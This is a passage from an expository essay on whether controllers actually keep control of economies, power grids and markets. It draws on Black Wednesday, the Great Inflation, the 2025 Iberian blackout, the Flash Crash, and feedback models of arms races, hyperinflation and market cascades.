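| −0.2 to 0.4 | The instrument is too weak, since even the top of the range is less than half of what the bank needs |
| −2 to 2.2 | Nothing, since the range includes both no effect and twice the effect needed |
| 0.3 to 0.8 | The instrument works, but not well enough |
| 1.2 to 2.0 | The instrument is strong enough |

The first and third results support a finding of lost control only if the instrument used to be strong enough.

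The Romers' 2004 paper contains an uninformative null result. Four years after a shock, their range for industrial production ran from a fall of 6.4% to a rise of 3.0%. They note that this range includes both no effect and the largest effect they found at any time. A headline that the Fed had "no significant effect on output after four years" would be accurate but wouldn't show whether the effect had gone.

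A narrow range can mislead too. When the effect on prices is estimated from the actual funds rate, the range runs from a fall of 1.4% to a rise of 3.3%, which excludes the 5.9% fall found using the shocks. Anyone who applied the table to this range would wrongly conclude that the instrument was too weak. The range accounts for chance but not for the thermostat problem, so the table works only for estimates already corrected for that problem.

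A policy instrument's side effects can matter as much as its intended effect. In the first section's illustrative claim, the central bank is allowed to add at most two percentage points to unemployment. If the Romers' averages from 2023 applied to it, and the effects grew in proportion to the tightening, it could lower inflation by just under two points within that limit. That could bring inflation of 4.5% back below 3%, but not inflation of 9%. Even the smaller reduction might take longer than the two years allowed, because inflation goes on falling into the third year after a shock.

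A failure is stronger evidence of lost control if the controller tried hard. Britain made a large but brief effort to hold its exchange rate in 1992, while the Federal Reserve made no sustained effort to reduce inflation for much of the 1970s.

### Sterling on 16 September 1992

Britain joined the Exchange Rate Mechanism (ERM), whose members kept their currencies within set bands against one another, in October 1990. The pound was not supposed to fall below 2.7780 German marks. The authorities' two main instruments were buying pounds with foreign currency and raising interest rates so that holding pounds paid better.

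Germany was keeping its interest rates high to contain the inflation that followed reunification, while Britain's economy was weak and needed lower rates. Traders noticed the conflict. Bank of England officials themselves doubted that the markets would find a defensive rate rise credible, because it was so clearly at odds with what the domestic economy needed. Their account gives the sequence:

| Time | Action | Result |
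|---|---|---|
| 8:00 to 9:00, 16 September | The Bank buys pounds very heavily, with help from the German and French central banks | The pound falls to its floor later in the morning |
| 11:00 | Interest rate raised from 10% to 12% | The pound stays at its floor |
| 14:15 | A further rise to 15% announced for the next day | The pound stays at its floor, though the Bank has to buy pounds less rapidly |
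| Just after 19:30 | Britain suspends its ERM membership and cancels the rise to 15% | The pound drops quickly |
| 9:30, 17 September | Interest rate returned to 10% | The pound is at 2.61 marks by the 18th |

The Bank of England sold almost $40 billion of foreign currency in August and September 1992, according to The Herald's report on figures the Treasury released in 2005. HM Treasury's *The cost of Black Wednesday reconsidered* (2005) put the loss at £3.3 billion.

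The rate rises achieved so little because the interest on a short loan was far smaller than the profit a trader could expect if the pound fell. Suppose a trader expected the pound to lose 10% within a week. He could borrow pounds, sell them for marks, and buy the pounds back for less after the fall. At 15% a year, borrowing for a week cost about 0.3%. The interest rate would have had to be about 520% a year to cancel the expected profit. Sweden, which was defending a similar exchange rate promise, raised its marginal rate to 500% the same day and kept its promise until November.

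The second British rate rise even convinced some investors that the policy was about to end. Share prices recovered and government bonds rallied after the announcement, because investors expected both the pound and interest rates to fall.

The Bank spent reserves on an enormous scale but used interest rates only at the very end, so this was a test at full effort of the first instrument but not the second. OMFIF's *Treasury documents reveal warnings on UK exchange rate mishaps* (2023) notes that Britain had cut rates when it joined and, as pressure built in 1992, did not raise them until the final hours. We therefore don't know whether a rise in July, or a rate as high as Sweden's in September, would have held the pound. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that, by that evening, the government could no longer keep the pound above its floor by measures it was willing to take.

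The exchange rate gave little warning, as the pound fell by less than 1% against the mark between 24 August and the close on 16 September. The growing purchases needed to hold it there were a much better sign of trouble, just as the wide control movements were for the iced aircraft in the simulator.

When Britain left the European Exchange Rate Mechanism (ERM) in September 1992, it had lost control of its exchange rate but not of its domestic interest rates. Membership had prevented it from keeping rates much below Germany's. It returned its rate to 10% the morning after it left and cut it by another point before the end of the month. France kept its currency in the ERM that September by raising a key rate by 2.5 points, with open support from the German central bank. A rate rise could still work in the ERM, but its effect depended on whether traders thought the government would persist and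 Germany would help.

### The Great Inflation

Bryan's *The Great Inflation*, a history published by the Federal Reserve, reports that US inflation rose from a little over 1% in 1964 to more than 14% in 1980. For much of that time, the Fed's instrument appeared not to work, since interest rates rose at times and inflation rose as well.

Monetary policy seemed ineffective partly because observers watched nominal interest rates instead of inflation-adjusted ones. If the interest rate rises by three points while expected inflation rises by four, borrowing becomes cheaper in real terms, because people will repay their loans in money that is losing value faster. The Congressional Research Service (2022) notes that inflation-adjusted rates were low in the 1970s and sometimes negative. The Fed had often not tightened policy at all, so persistent inflation did not show that tightening would fail.

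Many officials thought tight monetary policy would fail to stop inflation or would do too much damage. *The Most Dangerous Idea in Federal Reserve History* (Romer and Romer, 2012) quotes a staff economist who told the committee in May 1971 that there was "something like a 4 per cent floor" on inflation. Arthur Burns, the chairman, told Congress that July that even a long period of high unemployment might not stop it. In July 1979 the staff again saw few monetary policy options that would make much difference over the next year or two. The officials accepted that sufficiently tight policy would work in principle, but considered it too damaging and politically impossible.

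In a lecture on 30 September 1979, Burns said that the Fed, in the abstract, had the power to stop the inflation when it began (quoted by the Mises Institute, 2005). But he also thought that central banks had only a "very limited" practical capacity to curb an inflation driven by politics (quoted by Mises Wire).

Six days later, the Fed began to show that it could bring inflation down. At a special meeting on 6 October 1979, its committee, now under Paul Volcker, decided to restrict the growth of the money supply and let interest rates go as high as that required. The funds rate rose from 10% at the start of 1979 to 19% by the middle of 1981, according to the St. Louis Fed's *The Great Inflation* (2012). A sharp downturn in the spring of 1980 led the committee to loosen policy, and Romer and Romer date its second serious attempt to May 1981. By November 1982, inflation was below 5%.

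The Fed's effort to bring down inflation contributed to two recessions. Unemployment was just under 6% when Volcker took office in August 1979 and peaked at nearly 11% in late 1982. Not all of this was due to the Fed, and the St. Louis Fed mentions other factors. But most economists credit monetary policy with ending the inflation, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Romers' estimate of its effect on prices hardly changes if they leave out the shocks from October 1979 to May 1981, so the evidence doesn't rest only on Volcker's first moves.

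This is good evidence that the Fed had latent control of inflation when Volcker arrived. It had the same basic instrument and similar legal powers before and after October 1979, and the main change was its willingness to use them. It is harder to say whether it had latent control in 1971 or 1975. *Political Constraints on Monetary Policy During the Great Inflation* (2008) argues that politics held the Fed back until 1979. The answer depends on whether the president and Congress would have blocked a serious tightening or only complained about it.

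The Fed's control of inflation under Volcker also came with a rise in unemployment of about five points, far more than the two allowed in the first section's illustrative claim. Someone who would accept only a two-point rise could reasonably say that the Fed did not control inflation even then.

Policymakers' opinions are weak evidence of whether their instruments work. In the early 1930s, many Fed officials thought they had done all they could against the Depression, because interest rates were low and banks had plenty of reserves. Yet the money stock fell by 26% between 1929 and 1933. Romer and Romer consider pessimism about what policy can do a more important source of the Fed's mistakes than overconfidence, though they accept that overconfidence in the 1960s helped start the inflation that followed.

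### When people anticipate the controller

The overconfidence of the 1960s came from a real pattern in the data. Unemployment tended to be lower when inflation was higher, so officials thought they could reduce unemployment permanently by accepting a little more inflation. In 1967 and 1968, Edmund Phelps and Milton Friedman warned that the drop in unemployment would not last.

Suppose unemployment is 5% whenever inflation matches what people expect, and each point of unexpected inflation lowers it by half a point. Employers hire more workers because their prices are rising faster than the wages they agreed to pay. If people expect 2% inflation and get 4%, unemployment falls to 4%. But the next year workers expect 4% and ask for higher wages, so inflation of 4% returns unemployment to 5%. Keeping unemployment at 4% would take inflation of 6% that year, 8% the next and 10% the year after. If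 people understood the policy from the start, they would expect the higher inflation, and unemployment would stay at 5%.

The warning proved correct. According to Bryan, inflation was 1% and unemployment 5% in 1964. Ten years later, inflation was over 12% and unemployment above 7%. Cochrane (2018), in *Friedman 1968 at 50*, observes that the old correlation between inflation and unemployment reversed as soon as policymakers tried to use it.

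In 1976 Robert Lucas turned this into a general objection, now known as the Lucas critique, to the way economists evaluated policies. People base their decisions partly on what they expect the controller to do. When the controller adopts a new rule, they change their behaviour, so a gain measured under the old rule may not hold under the new one. The objection applies even to the Romers' shocks, which show how the economy responded to departures from the Fed's usual behaviour. A permanent change that everyone knows about might have a larger or smaller effect.

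Goodhart's law, which Charles Goodhart proposed in 1975 while he was an adviser at the Bank of England, is that a statistical regularity tends to break down once officials try to use it for control. The field office that rejects incomplete benefit claims on day 29 is an example. The average time to a decision may have been a good guide to how long people waited for their money before anyone set a deadline, but not afterwards. A minister who measured her gain by the official figure would think it was high, even though her gain over the actual wait might be close to zero.

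Goodhart's law and Friedman's thermostat are easy to confuse because a familiar correlation disappears in both. If money growth stops predicting inflation, banks may have found ways around monetary controls, or the central bank may be adjusting the money supply so well that inflation no longer moves. To find out which, an observer needs to see what happens to inflation after the central bank changes the money supply for a reason other than controlling inflation.

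Anticipation can also make an instrument more effective. In 1978 the economist Arthur Okun estimated that lowering inflation by one percentage point would mean losing about 10% of a year's output. By that estimate, the fall of about six points under Volcker should have meant losing 60% of a year's output, but the actual loss was about 20%. One likely reason is that people came to believe the Fed would persist, and so built less future inflation into their prices and wage demands.

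## Whether correction can arrive in time

An instrument can work well and still act too late. The Romers estimate that US prices hardly moved for 22 months after a monetary shock, so the Federal Reserve can influence inflation two years from now but has very little effect on next month's.

Delay is the time from a change in the system until a correction takes effect, and it has four parts. Detection ends when a person or device recognises the change, decision ends when the controller orders a correction, transmission ends when the instrument has moved, and effect ends when the outcome responds. The table compares these delays for a central bank facing rising inflation and a grid operator who manually switches on a shunt reactor to lower a high voltage.

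| Part of the delay | Central bank | Grid operator |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Several weeks, until the inflation figures come out | Seconds |
| Decision | Up to about six weeks, until the committee next meets | As long as the operator takes to choose a reactor and think through the consequences |
| Transmission | About a day | The time it takes to switch the reactor on |
| Effect | Nearly two years | Almost none |

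Publishing inflation figures a week earlier would hardly help this bank, because most of its delay comes from the slow response of prices. On the grid, almost all of the delay comes from people, and an automatic switch could remove it. An observer can measure the first three parts of the delay from timestamps in logs, meeting minutes and messages, but must estimate the fourth, as the Romers did.

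### How delay shrinks the safe set

In the earlier example, an outcome drifts 20% further from its target each period and the controller can remove at most 1 per period. The controller can keep the outcome within bounds only from inside the safe set, which runs from −5 to 5. Suppose the first correction now takes effect only after four periods. By then the outcome has grown by a factor of 1.2⁴, or about 2.07, so it must start within 5/2.07, or about 2.4, of the target to still be in the safe set. An outcome that starts at 3 will have reached 6.2, and even full correction can no longer bring it back.

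The same comparison can be made in units of time:

time left = log(5/x) / log(1.2)

An outcome at 3 has 2.8 periods left before it crosses the boundary, and one at 1 has 8.8. If correction is delayed by four periods, it therefore comes too late for the first outcome but in time for the second. Delay is much more dangerous when growth is faster. If the outcome doubled each period, a four-period delay would lower the boundary from 1 to 1/16.

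Disturbances make delay more dangerous because they build up while the controller waits. With disturbances of up to 0.4 per period, the safe set runs from −3 to 3 without a delay, but only from about −0.4 to 0.4 with a four-period delay. With a six-period delay, even an outcome exactly on target isn't safe, although the readings look perfect and the controller is just as strong.

### Correcting too late and too hard

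A late correction can also cause trouble in a system that would not run away on its own. Suppose an outcome stays wherever the last push left it, and each period the controller pushes it back by half the deviation shown in the latest reading. A disturbance then moves the outcome 4 above target. The table compares the results when readings are current and when they are three periods old.

| Period | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
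|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current readings | 4 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Readings three periods old | 4 | 4 | −2 | −5 | 0.5 | 6 |

Because its readings are old, the controller keeps pushing the outcome down after it has passed the target, and the swings grow from 4 to 5 to 6. Removing only a tenth of the deviation each period would bring the outcome back without overshooting, but getting halfway would take about eight periods.

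When an outcome grows on its own, a controller has less room to correct it gently. Suppose that, in the earlier example with 20% growth, the controller has no limit on its strength and each period subtracts a fixed share of a reading that is four periods old. If the share is below 20%, the outcome drifts away, and if it is above about 27%, the swings grow. With readings five periods old, no fixed share works. A controller can still succeed if it calculates where the outcome will be when the correction takes effect, taking into account the corrections already on their way.

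Swings that grow after each correction suggest that the controller is acting too late or too hard, not that its instrument is too weak. Using the instrument more forcefully would make the swings worse.

### Load, lag, gain and lead

The political scientist Karl Deutsch applied this kind of reasoning to governments in *The Nerves of Government* (1963). In *Berechnendes Regieren*, Seibel (2012) calls the book a paradigm shift in a tradition of modelling politics on technology, which he traces to Thomas Hobbes. Deutsch thought of a government as tracking a moving target and proposed four measures of how well it could do this. The last column suggests how to measure them today.

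| Measure | Meaning | A way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Load | How far and how fast the situation moves away from the goal | New claims per caseworker per week, or how fast a grid's voltage would change if nobody acted |
| Lag | Time between receiving information and acting on it | Timestamps on reports, decisions and orders |
| Gain | Size of the response to a given deviation | How far a central bank raises its rate for each point of excess inflation in its forecast |
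| Lead | How far ahead the government predicts correctly | The longest horizon at which its forecasts beat the assumption that nothing will change |

Deutsch uses "gain" to mean how strongly the controller responds to the outcome, not how strongly the outcome responds to the instrument, as in the previous section. In the table of swings, his gain is the share of the deviation that the controller removes. His lag includes decision and transmission but not detection and effect, so a government can have a short lag and still always be too late.

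He expected a government to do worse as load and lag increase and better as lead increases. More gain helps up to a point, after which the government overshoots. Lead matters most where nobody can shorten the lag. For example, a central bank whose instrument takes nearly two years to affect prices needs to forecast inflation about two years ahead.

Deutsch's scheme includes no fixed limit on lag, because how much is too much depends on how fast the system moves. *Momentum and control* argues that lags and distortions in feedback easily overwhelm democracies, but it is a conceptual paper that takes its examples from the news. Testing the claim would require timing a government's responses and comparing them with how fast its problems develop.

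### Ninety seconds in Spain and Portugal

On the morning of 28 April 2025, grid operators' calculations showed that the Iberian grid could survive any single failure on their list. At 12:32 the voltage was below 420 kilovolts, within even Portugal's stricter limit. By 12:33:29 mainland Spain and Portugal had lost all power.

Voltage depends largely on reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that moves back and forth without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. Power lines absorb it when heavily loaded and produce it when lightly loaded, so voltage tends to rise when they carry less power.

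In the half hour before the collapse, power oscillated across the grid twice, from 12:03 to 12:08 and from 12:19 to 12:22. Bialek (2026), in *Iberian blackout*, attributes the first oscillation to faulty controls at a solar plant and the second to a well-known swing between Iberia and eastern Europe. To calm them, operators reconnected ten 400-kilovolt lines and reduced exports to France. These measures worked, but they left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. Operators had also switched off some shunt reactors, which lower voltage, because the voltage was low during the oscillations.

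The sequence below comes from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the final report, except for the time of the final collapse, which comes from Digital Substation.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise. Large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts, and small wind and solar units lose another 208 |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 megawatts of generation with it |
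| 12:33:16 to 12:33:18 | Plants producing another 1,655 megawatts disconnect |
| 12:33:19 | The grid begins to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and automatic load shedding starts |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, disconnects |
| 12:33:29 | Total blackout |

Each loss of generation led to the next because a Spanish rule required renewable plants to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. When a plant cut its output or disconnected, it absorbed less, which raised the voltage and disconnected others. Rooftop solar systems, most of which no operator could monitor, disconnected too. Investigators still don't know why some of the small generators disconnected in the first minute.

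The grid lost step with Europe 79 seconds after the voltage began to rise, which was too soon for staff to connect the remaining reactors manually. The readings arrived quickly enough and a reactor acts almost at once, so the delay that prevented correction was in deciding to connect the reactors and sending the instruction.

Operators may have been short of time all morning. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) counts more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage. In one ten-minute span, operators switched off 17 reactors and reconnected five lines. The programs that check whether a grid would survive its next failure typically run every five to fifteen minutes, so operators switching that fast may be relying on results that are already out of date. EPRI also found that the voltage was too sensitive to the operators' actions.

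EPRI suggests treating rapid voltage movement as a sign that operators have lost control if it happens while the grid is in a steady state or after a step they had planned. This sign is useful because it can appear before anything disconnects, but EPRI doesn't say how rapid the movement has to be. Iberdrola and Endesa, two of Spain's largest electricity companies, paid for EPRI's review and have an interest in how people judge the grid operator.

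Load shedding, which automatically disconnects customers, was fast enough and worked as designed, but it was the wrong correction for excessive voltage. It reduced the load on the lines and disconnected equipment that had been absorbing reactive power. According to Bialek, this raised the voltage further and caused more generators to disconnect.

ENTSO-E's panel of 49 experts blamed a combination of problems, none of which would have brought down the grid alone. Besides the rule for renewable plants, the manual reactors and the unseen solar systems, it cited conventional power stations that gave less voltage support than they should have, protective equipment with the wrong settings, and the small gap between the permitted voltage and the voltage at which plants disconnect. The panel's simulations indicate that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but more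 inertia, which heavy spinning generators provide, would not have kept the grid synchronized with Europe's.

Maturana and Blackburn (2026) report that the blackout set off a political dispute over Spain's reliance on renewables and its plan to close nuclear plants. The comparison with Portugal suggests that how renewable plants operated mattered more than how many there were. Portugal requires renewable plants to help control voltage, and Bialek notes that its grid had no voltage problem of its own before Spain's collapse brought it down. The panel had no mandate to assign liability. In April 2026 Spain's energy regulator opened proceedings against both the grid operator and power companies.

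By 12:33 no person could have saved the grid. Earlier that day the operators may have had latent control. EPRI describes recordings in which they discuss a shortage of plants in the south that could control voltage, and say that the market's ranking of plants by price made it harder to start more. If they had the authority to start those plants anyway, they had a means of control that they didn't use. It isn't clear from the recordings whether they thought they had that authority.

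### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. The main official report comes from staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes that report at length and adds an analysis of trading by more than 15,000 accounts.

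At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis (futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) explains that these sales raised the volume, which made the program sell faster.

The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, absorbed some of the selling at first, but together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts. They sold about 2,000 of these shortly before the market reached its low. By 2:45:28 there were standing orders to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number that morning. SEC and CFTC staff found that the price had fallen more than 5% in under five minutes.

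At that moment the exchange's software paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. It does this when a chain of stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level, would move the price beyond a set limit. For the E-mini, the limit was six index points, or roughly half a percent. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. Trading then restarted with an auction, as it does each morning. The price stabilised and soon began to rise, and by 3:08 it had almost returned to its level before the drop.

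We can't tell from one case whether the pause caused the recovery, since the price might have turned then anyway. But the fund's program kept selling until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, so the recovery didn't depend on the seller stopping. Many individual shares, which had no such market-wide pause, kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades were at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40. Later that month the SEC was working with the exchanges on pauses for individual shares.

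The cause of the fall is less clear than the sequence of events. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that "there was no one culprit" and pointed to bad economic news from Europe and a market that was already short of buyers. In 2011 an earlier version of the paper by Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse. The published version finds that these traders didn't change their usual pattern of trading as prices fell, but had far too little capacity to absorb a sale of that size.

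### Rules prepared in advance

Nobody at the exchange could have noticed the missing buyers, agreed on a response and stopped trading in the time available. People had chosen the six points and the five seconds long before, so a computer only had to detect the problem and send the signal to stop, which it could do almost instantly. The pause therefore shortened the exchange's delay and, by stopping the price from moving, gave new buyers more time to arrive.

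Grid operators can prepare rules in the same way. When a fault lasted seven seconds in Sweden in 2022, automatic controls switched 35 voltage-regulating devices in quick succession. EPRI reports that this helped prevent a collapse and kept customers from losing power. France has automated about half of its devices of this kind. ENTSO-E's panel recommends controlling voltage-regulating reactors automatically, because manual switching was too slow in Spain.

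A fair objection is that humans then control only the rule. Nobody decided at 2:45:28 that a pause was wise, and nobody could have judged within five seconds whether it was working. If the rule had been bad, people would have found out only afterwards, as they did with Iberian load shedding. A rule prepared in advance also covers only the disturbances its designers thought of.

The objection is right about those few seconds, but a claim that people control a system can cover a longer period. Over months and years, people can test a rule, see how it performs and replace it. This is a second, slower feedback loop, in which people must also detect a problem, decide what to do, transmit the decision and wait for it to take effect. People still control the outcome through the rule if this loop keeps pace with changes in the system. If it falls behind, their control is only nominal, even though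 the machines follow the rule exactly.

An observer can measure the slower loop by timing how long after a near miss the rules change. Spain's loop was slow. According to Digital Substation, the operating procedure that allowed 435 kilovolts dates from 1998, when Spain had almost no solar power. Bialek reports that wind and solar were supplying about 70% of the country's generation shortly before the blackout. Power Magazine reports that the panel found root causes remarkably similar to those of a 2024 grid failure in south-east Europe, and the voltage in Spain had repeatedly exceeded its limits before. The Spanish operator began authorising renewable plants to help control the voltage only after the blackout.

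## Runaway feedback and how to measure it

The mutual fund's program on 6 May 2010 sold faster when trading volume rose, and its own sales raised the volume. This is reinforcing feedback, in which a change sets off reactions that push further in the same direction. In correcting feedback, the reactions oppose the change, as when a thermostat turns on the heating in a cold room. Most large systems contain both. When house prices rise, some people hurry to buy before prices rise further, while others can no longer afford to buy.

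Reinforcing feedback doesn't always run away. Suppose a 1% fall in a share price frightens holders into selling, which causes a further fall of 0.5%, then one of 0.25%, and so on. The total fall levels off at 2%. If each fall instead caused one that was 10% larger, the total would be 16% after ten rounds and still growing. A system runs away when each reaction causes a larger one. The earlier example with 20% growth assumed this. Models of arms races, hyperinflation and trading are attempts to predict when a system will run away.

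### Arms races

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. If x and y are the arms of two rival countries, his model is

change in x per year = ky − αx + g

change in y per year = lx − βy + h

Here k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, α and β measure restraint from cost and fatigue, and g and h are standing grievances. Spending runs away if the product of the reactions, kl, exceeds the product of the restraints, αβ.

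Suppose both restraints are 0.6 and both grievances are 1. With reactions of 0.5, the product of the reactions is 0.25, below the restraints' product of 0.36, and each country's arms settle at 10. With reactions of 0.7, the product of the reactions is 0.49, and arms end up growing by roughly 10% a year without limit. Neither side has to be aggressive for this to happen. Even if both are content, so that g and h are −1, reactions of 0.7 produce a race once both countries' arms exceed 10. According to the lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, Richardson thought that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions was "really only defensiveness".

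He tested the model on the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary before the war. For simplicity, he assumed that the two alliances had equal reactions and restraints. The best fit put the tipping point at about £195 million of combined spending.

| | 1909 | 1910 | 1911 | 1912 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined budgets, £ million | 199.2 | 204.8 | 214.9 | 238.7 | 289.0 |
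| Amount above £195 million | 4 | 10 | 20 | 44 | 94 |

The excess slightly more than doubled every year, as it would in runaway growth. But the data cover only one arms race over five years, and Richardson chose the £195 million to fit them. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, points out that a military-industrial lobby inside each country could produce the same curve without either side reacting to the other. So could a common response to a third country. Smith concludes that evidence of stable equations of this kind in military spending is limited. India and Pakistan seemed to follow one from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

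The threshold also depends on what each country reacts to and how many countries are involved. If each of two countries responds to the gap between their arsenals instead of to the other's total, the arsenals in Richardson's equations never run away. Adding a country can make a stable system unstable. Two countries with reactions of 0.5 and restraints of 0.6 are stable, but if three such countries each react to both of the others, each one's combined reaction is 1.0, which exceeds its restraint, and all three race. Checking each pair separately would miss this. Richardson said the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think", so a government that does stop to think can change how it reacts.

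### Hyperinflation

Phillip Cagan's 1956 model of hyperinflation describes a feedback loop through people's expectations. People who expect prices to rise faster try to hold less money, and their spending pushes prices up. QuantEcon's *Monetarist Theory of Price Levels with Adaptive Expectations* sets out the model's parts, including a rule for how people revise their expectations based on past inflation.

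Suppose people cut their money holdings by 5% for each extra point of monthly inflation they expect, and each month close a tenth of the gap between expected and actual inflation. If they come to expect one point more, they spend about 5% of their money, which pushes prices up by about 5%. They then raise their expectations by a tenth of that, or half a point. Each round is half the size of the last, so the process dies out. If they closed three tenths of the gap instead, each round would be 1.5 times the size of the last. Prices run away when the percentage cut in money holdings per point of expected inflation, multiplied by the fraction of the gap closed each month, exceeds one, even if the central bank prints no extra money.

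Cagan estimated the sensitivity in Germany at about 5.5, so German prices would have run away by themselves if people had closed more than about 18% of the gap each month. For Poland the threshold is about 43%. He thought that such self-generating inflations were possible but had "just not been observed" (quoted in Kiguel, 1989, *Budget Deficits, Stability, and the Monetary Dynamics of Hyperinflation*). But his estimates are shaky. They imply that Germany's government would have raised the most revenue by keeping inflation at about 20% a month, when it actually averaged 322%. QuantEcon's *Demand for Money during Hyperinflations under Rational Expectations* explains how this puzzle could come from biased estimates of sensitivity, which would also make the thresholds wrong.

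Kiguel traces the instability to the government's budget instead. A government that pays its bills with new money in effect taxes everyone who already holds money. Higher inflation raises the rate of this tax, but people respond by holding less money, so there is less to tax. With a sensitivity of 5, revenue peaks at inflation of 20% a month, when it equals about 7.4% of the money people would hold if prices were stable. A government that needs 10% can't raise it at any steady rate of inflation. It keeps printing, people keep reducing their holdings, and inflation accelerates. In Kiguel's model this happens even if everyone forecasts inflation perfectly, provided the money market takes time to adjust.

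Late tax payments make inflation worse. When prices rise 50% a month, a tax bill paid two months late is worth only 44% of its original value, so the deficit widens and the government prints more money.

Kiguel also finds that a runaway is harder to stop than to start. A small increase in the deficit can set it off, but returning the deficit to its old level may not end it, because by then people hold too little money to finance even the old deficit. The longer the government waits, the more it has to cut, much as FirstEnergy would have had to disconnect more customers with every line it lost.

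### Trades that cause trades

Alan Hawkes, a British statistician, published a model of events that trigger other events in 1971. Seismologists took it up for earthquakes and their aftershocks. In a market, the events might be price changes:

rate of events now = background rate + lingering effects of past events

The background rate covers events caused from outside, such as by news. The branching ratio, n, is the average number of further events that each event directly triggers. One outside event triggers n others, which trigger n² more, and so on, so the total including the original event is

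1 + n + n² + n³ + … = 1/(1 − n)

| Branching ratio | Total events per outside event | Share the market generates itself |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 90% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99% |

Above 1, a single event can start a cascade that never ends.

*Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* (Filimonov and Sornette, 2012) estimated n for the E-mini, the futures contract at the centre of the Flash Crash. The estimates used 24 million changes in the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices, split into windows of 10 to 30 minutes. The ratio rose from about 0.3 between 1998 and mid-2000 to between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007, as computers took over much of the trading. On these figures, outside news caused about 70% of price changes in the late 1990s and less than 30% a decade later. To check that n wasn't simply measuring how busy the market was, Filimonov and Sornette randomly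 reshuffled the times of each day's price changes. The reshuffled data gave a much lower ratio than the original data.

They then compared two days in spring 2010 with similar price falls and volumes. On 27 April, when a credit agency downgraded Greece, the ratio stayed in its normal range. On 6 May it was abnormally high by 2:30 p.m., around the time the mutual fund's sale began, and it reached 0.95 at the bottom of the crash, up from an earlier average of 0.72. By the formula, the number of price changes per outside event rose to 20, from fewer than 4.

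### The dispute over the branching ratio

Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, studied the same contract from 1998 to 2011 and estimated that n stayed close to 1 throughout, with no rise.

The two teams made different assumptions about how long one price change influences others. Filimonov and Sornette assumed that the influence fades exponentially, and their short windows could not capture influence that lasted for hours. Hardiman and colleagues fitted two months of data at a time and let the influence fade much more slowly. They also simulated a market in which n was always exactly 1 but reactions got faster over the years, and analysed it with Filimonov and Sornette's method. This gave estimates of n that were below 1 and rose steadily, much like the original finding, because more reactions fall inside a 30-minute window as they speed up.

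This explanation of the rise is convincing, but it doesn't refute all of the original claim. Hardiman and colleagues agreed that short-term self-excitation increased, and reserved judgement on the Flash Crash. Filimonov and Sornette had warned that their short windows probably made n too low.

The estimate of 1 has a problem of its own. In a steady market, n = 1 leaves no room for outside news, because any regular supply of it would make activity grow without limit. Estimates this high can also come from treating a changing background rate as constant. In a Hawkes model, the variance of the number of events in a long window is the average number divided by (1 − n)², so

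n = 1 − √(average / variance)

In a hypothetical market, no event ever triggers another. News arrives at random, but half the hours are quiet, with 80 events on average, and half are busy, with 120. The hourly counts have an overall average of 100 and a variance of 500, so the formula gives n = 0.55, which wrongly suggests that more than half the activity is self-generated.

Hardiman and colleagues corrected for the daily rhythm of busy mornings and quiet lunchtimes, but not for slower changes over weeks. According to *Social feedback amplifies emotional language in online video live chats* (2024), models that let the background rate vary over several months of financial data reject the hypothesis that markets sit at n = 1. Bankruptcies pose the same problem, because a recession can ruin many firms that have no dealings with one another. *Intermittency in firm bankruptcies from register data*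 (2026) adjusts for the economic cycle before estimating the ratio.

Letting the background vary by half hour and by day doesn't settle the matter, because a higher n with a lower background fits about as well as the reverse (*Event definition and the branching ratio*, 2026). The answer also depends on what people count. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) gets n of about 0.80 from the exchange's data packets, close to Filimonov and Sornette's figure, but the influence it measures fades within about 167 millionths of a second.

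The worst problem in detecting a runaway is that most researchers outside epidemiology fit models that only allow n below 1. *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* (2026) shows that if the data contain a short burst with n = 1.35, such a model returns a steady value just below 1. A market that briefly ran away then looks the same as one where n was always just below 1.

A regulator should therefore not use n to judge how close a market is to disaster. Comparing n with its own recent values, estimated in the same way, is more defensible, as Filimonov and Sornette did for 6 May. However, their evidence covers only one crash and one comparison day. At 2:30, n was above the level it exceeds 5% of the time. With a new reading every five minutes, or about 80 per trading day, an alarm set at that level would go off about four times on an average day.

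A high branching ratio can help the controller. If n is 0.9, preventing one event also prevents the nine that would, on average, have followed it. The five-second pause in the Flash Crash may have worked this way.

### Slower recovery from small shocks

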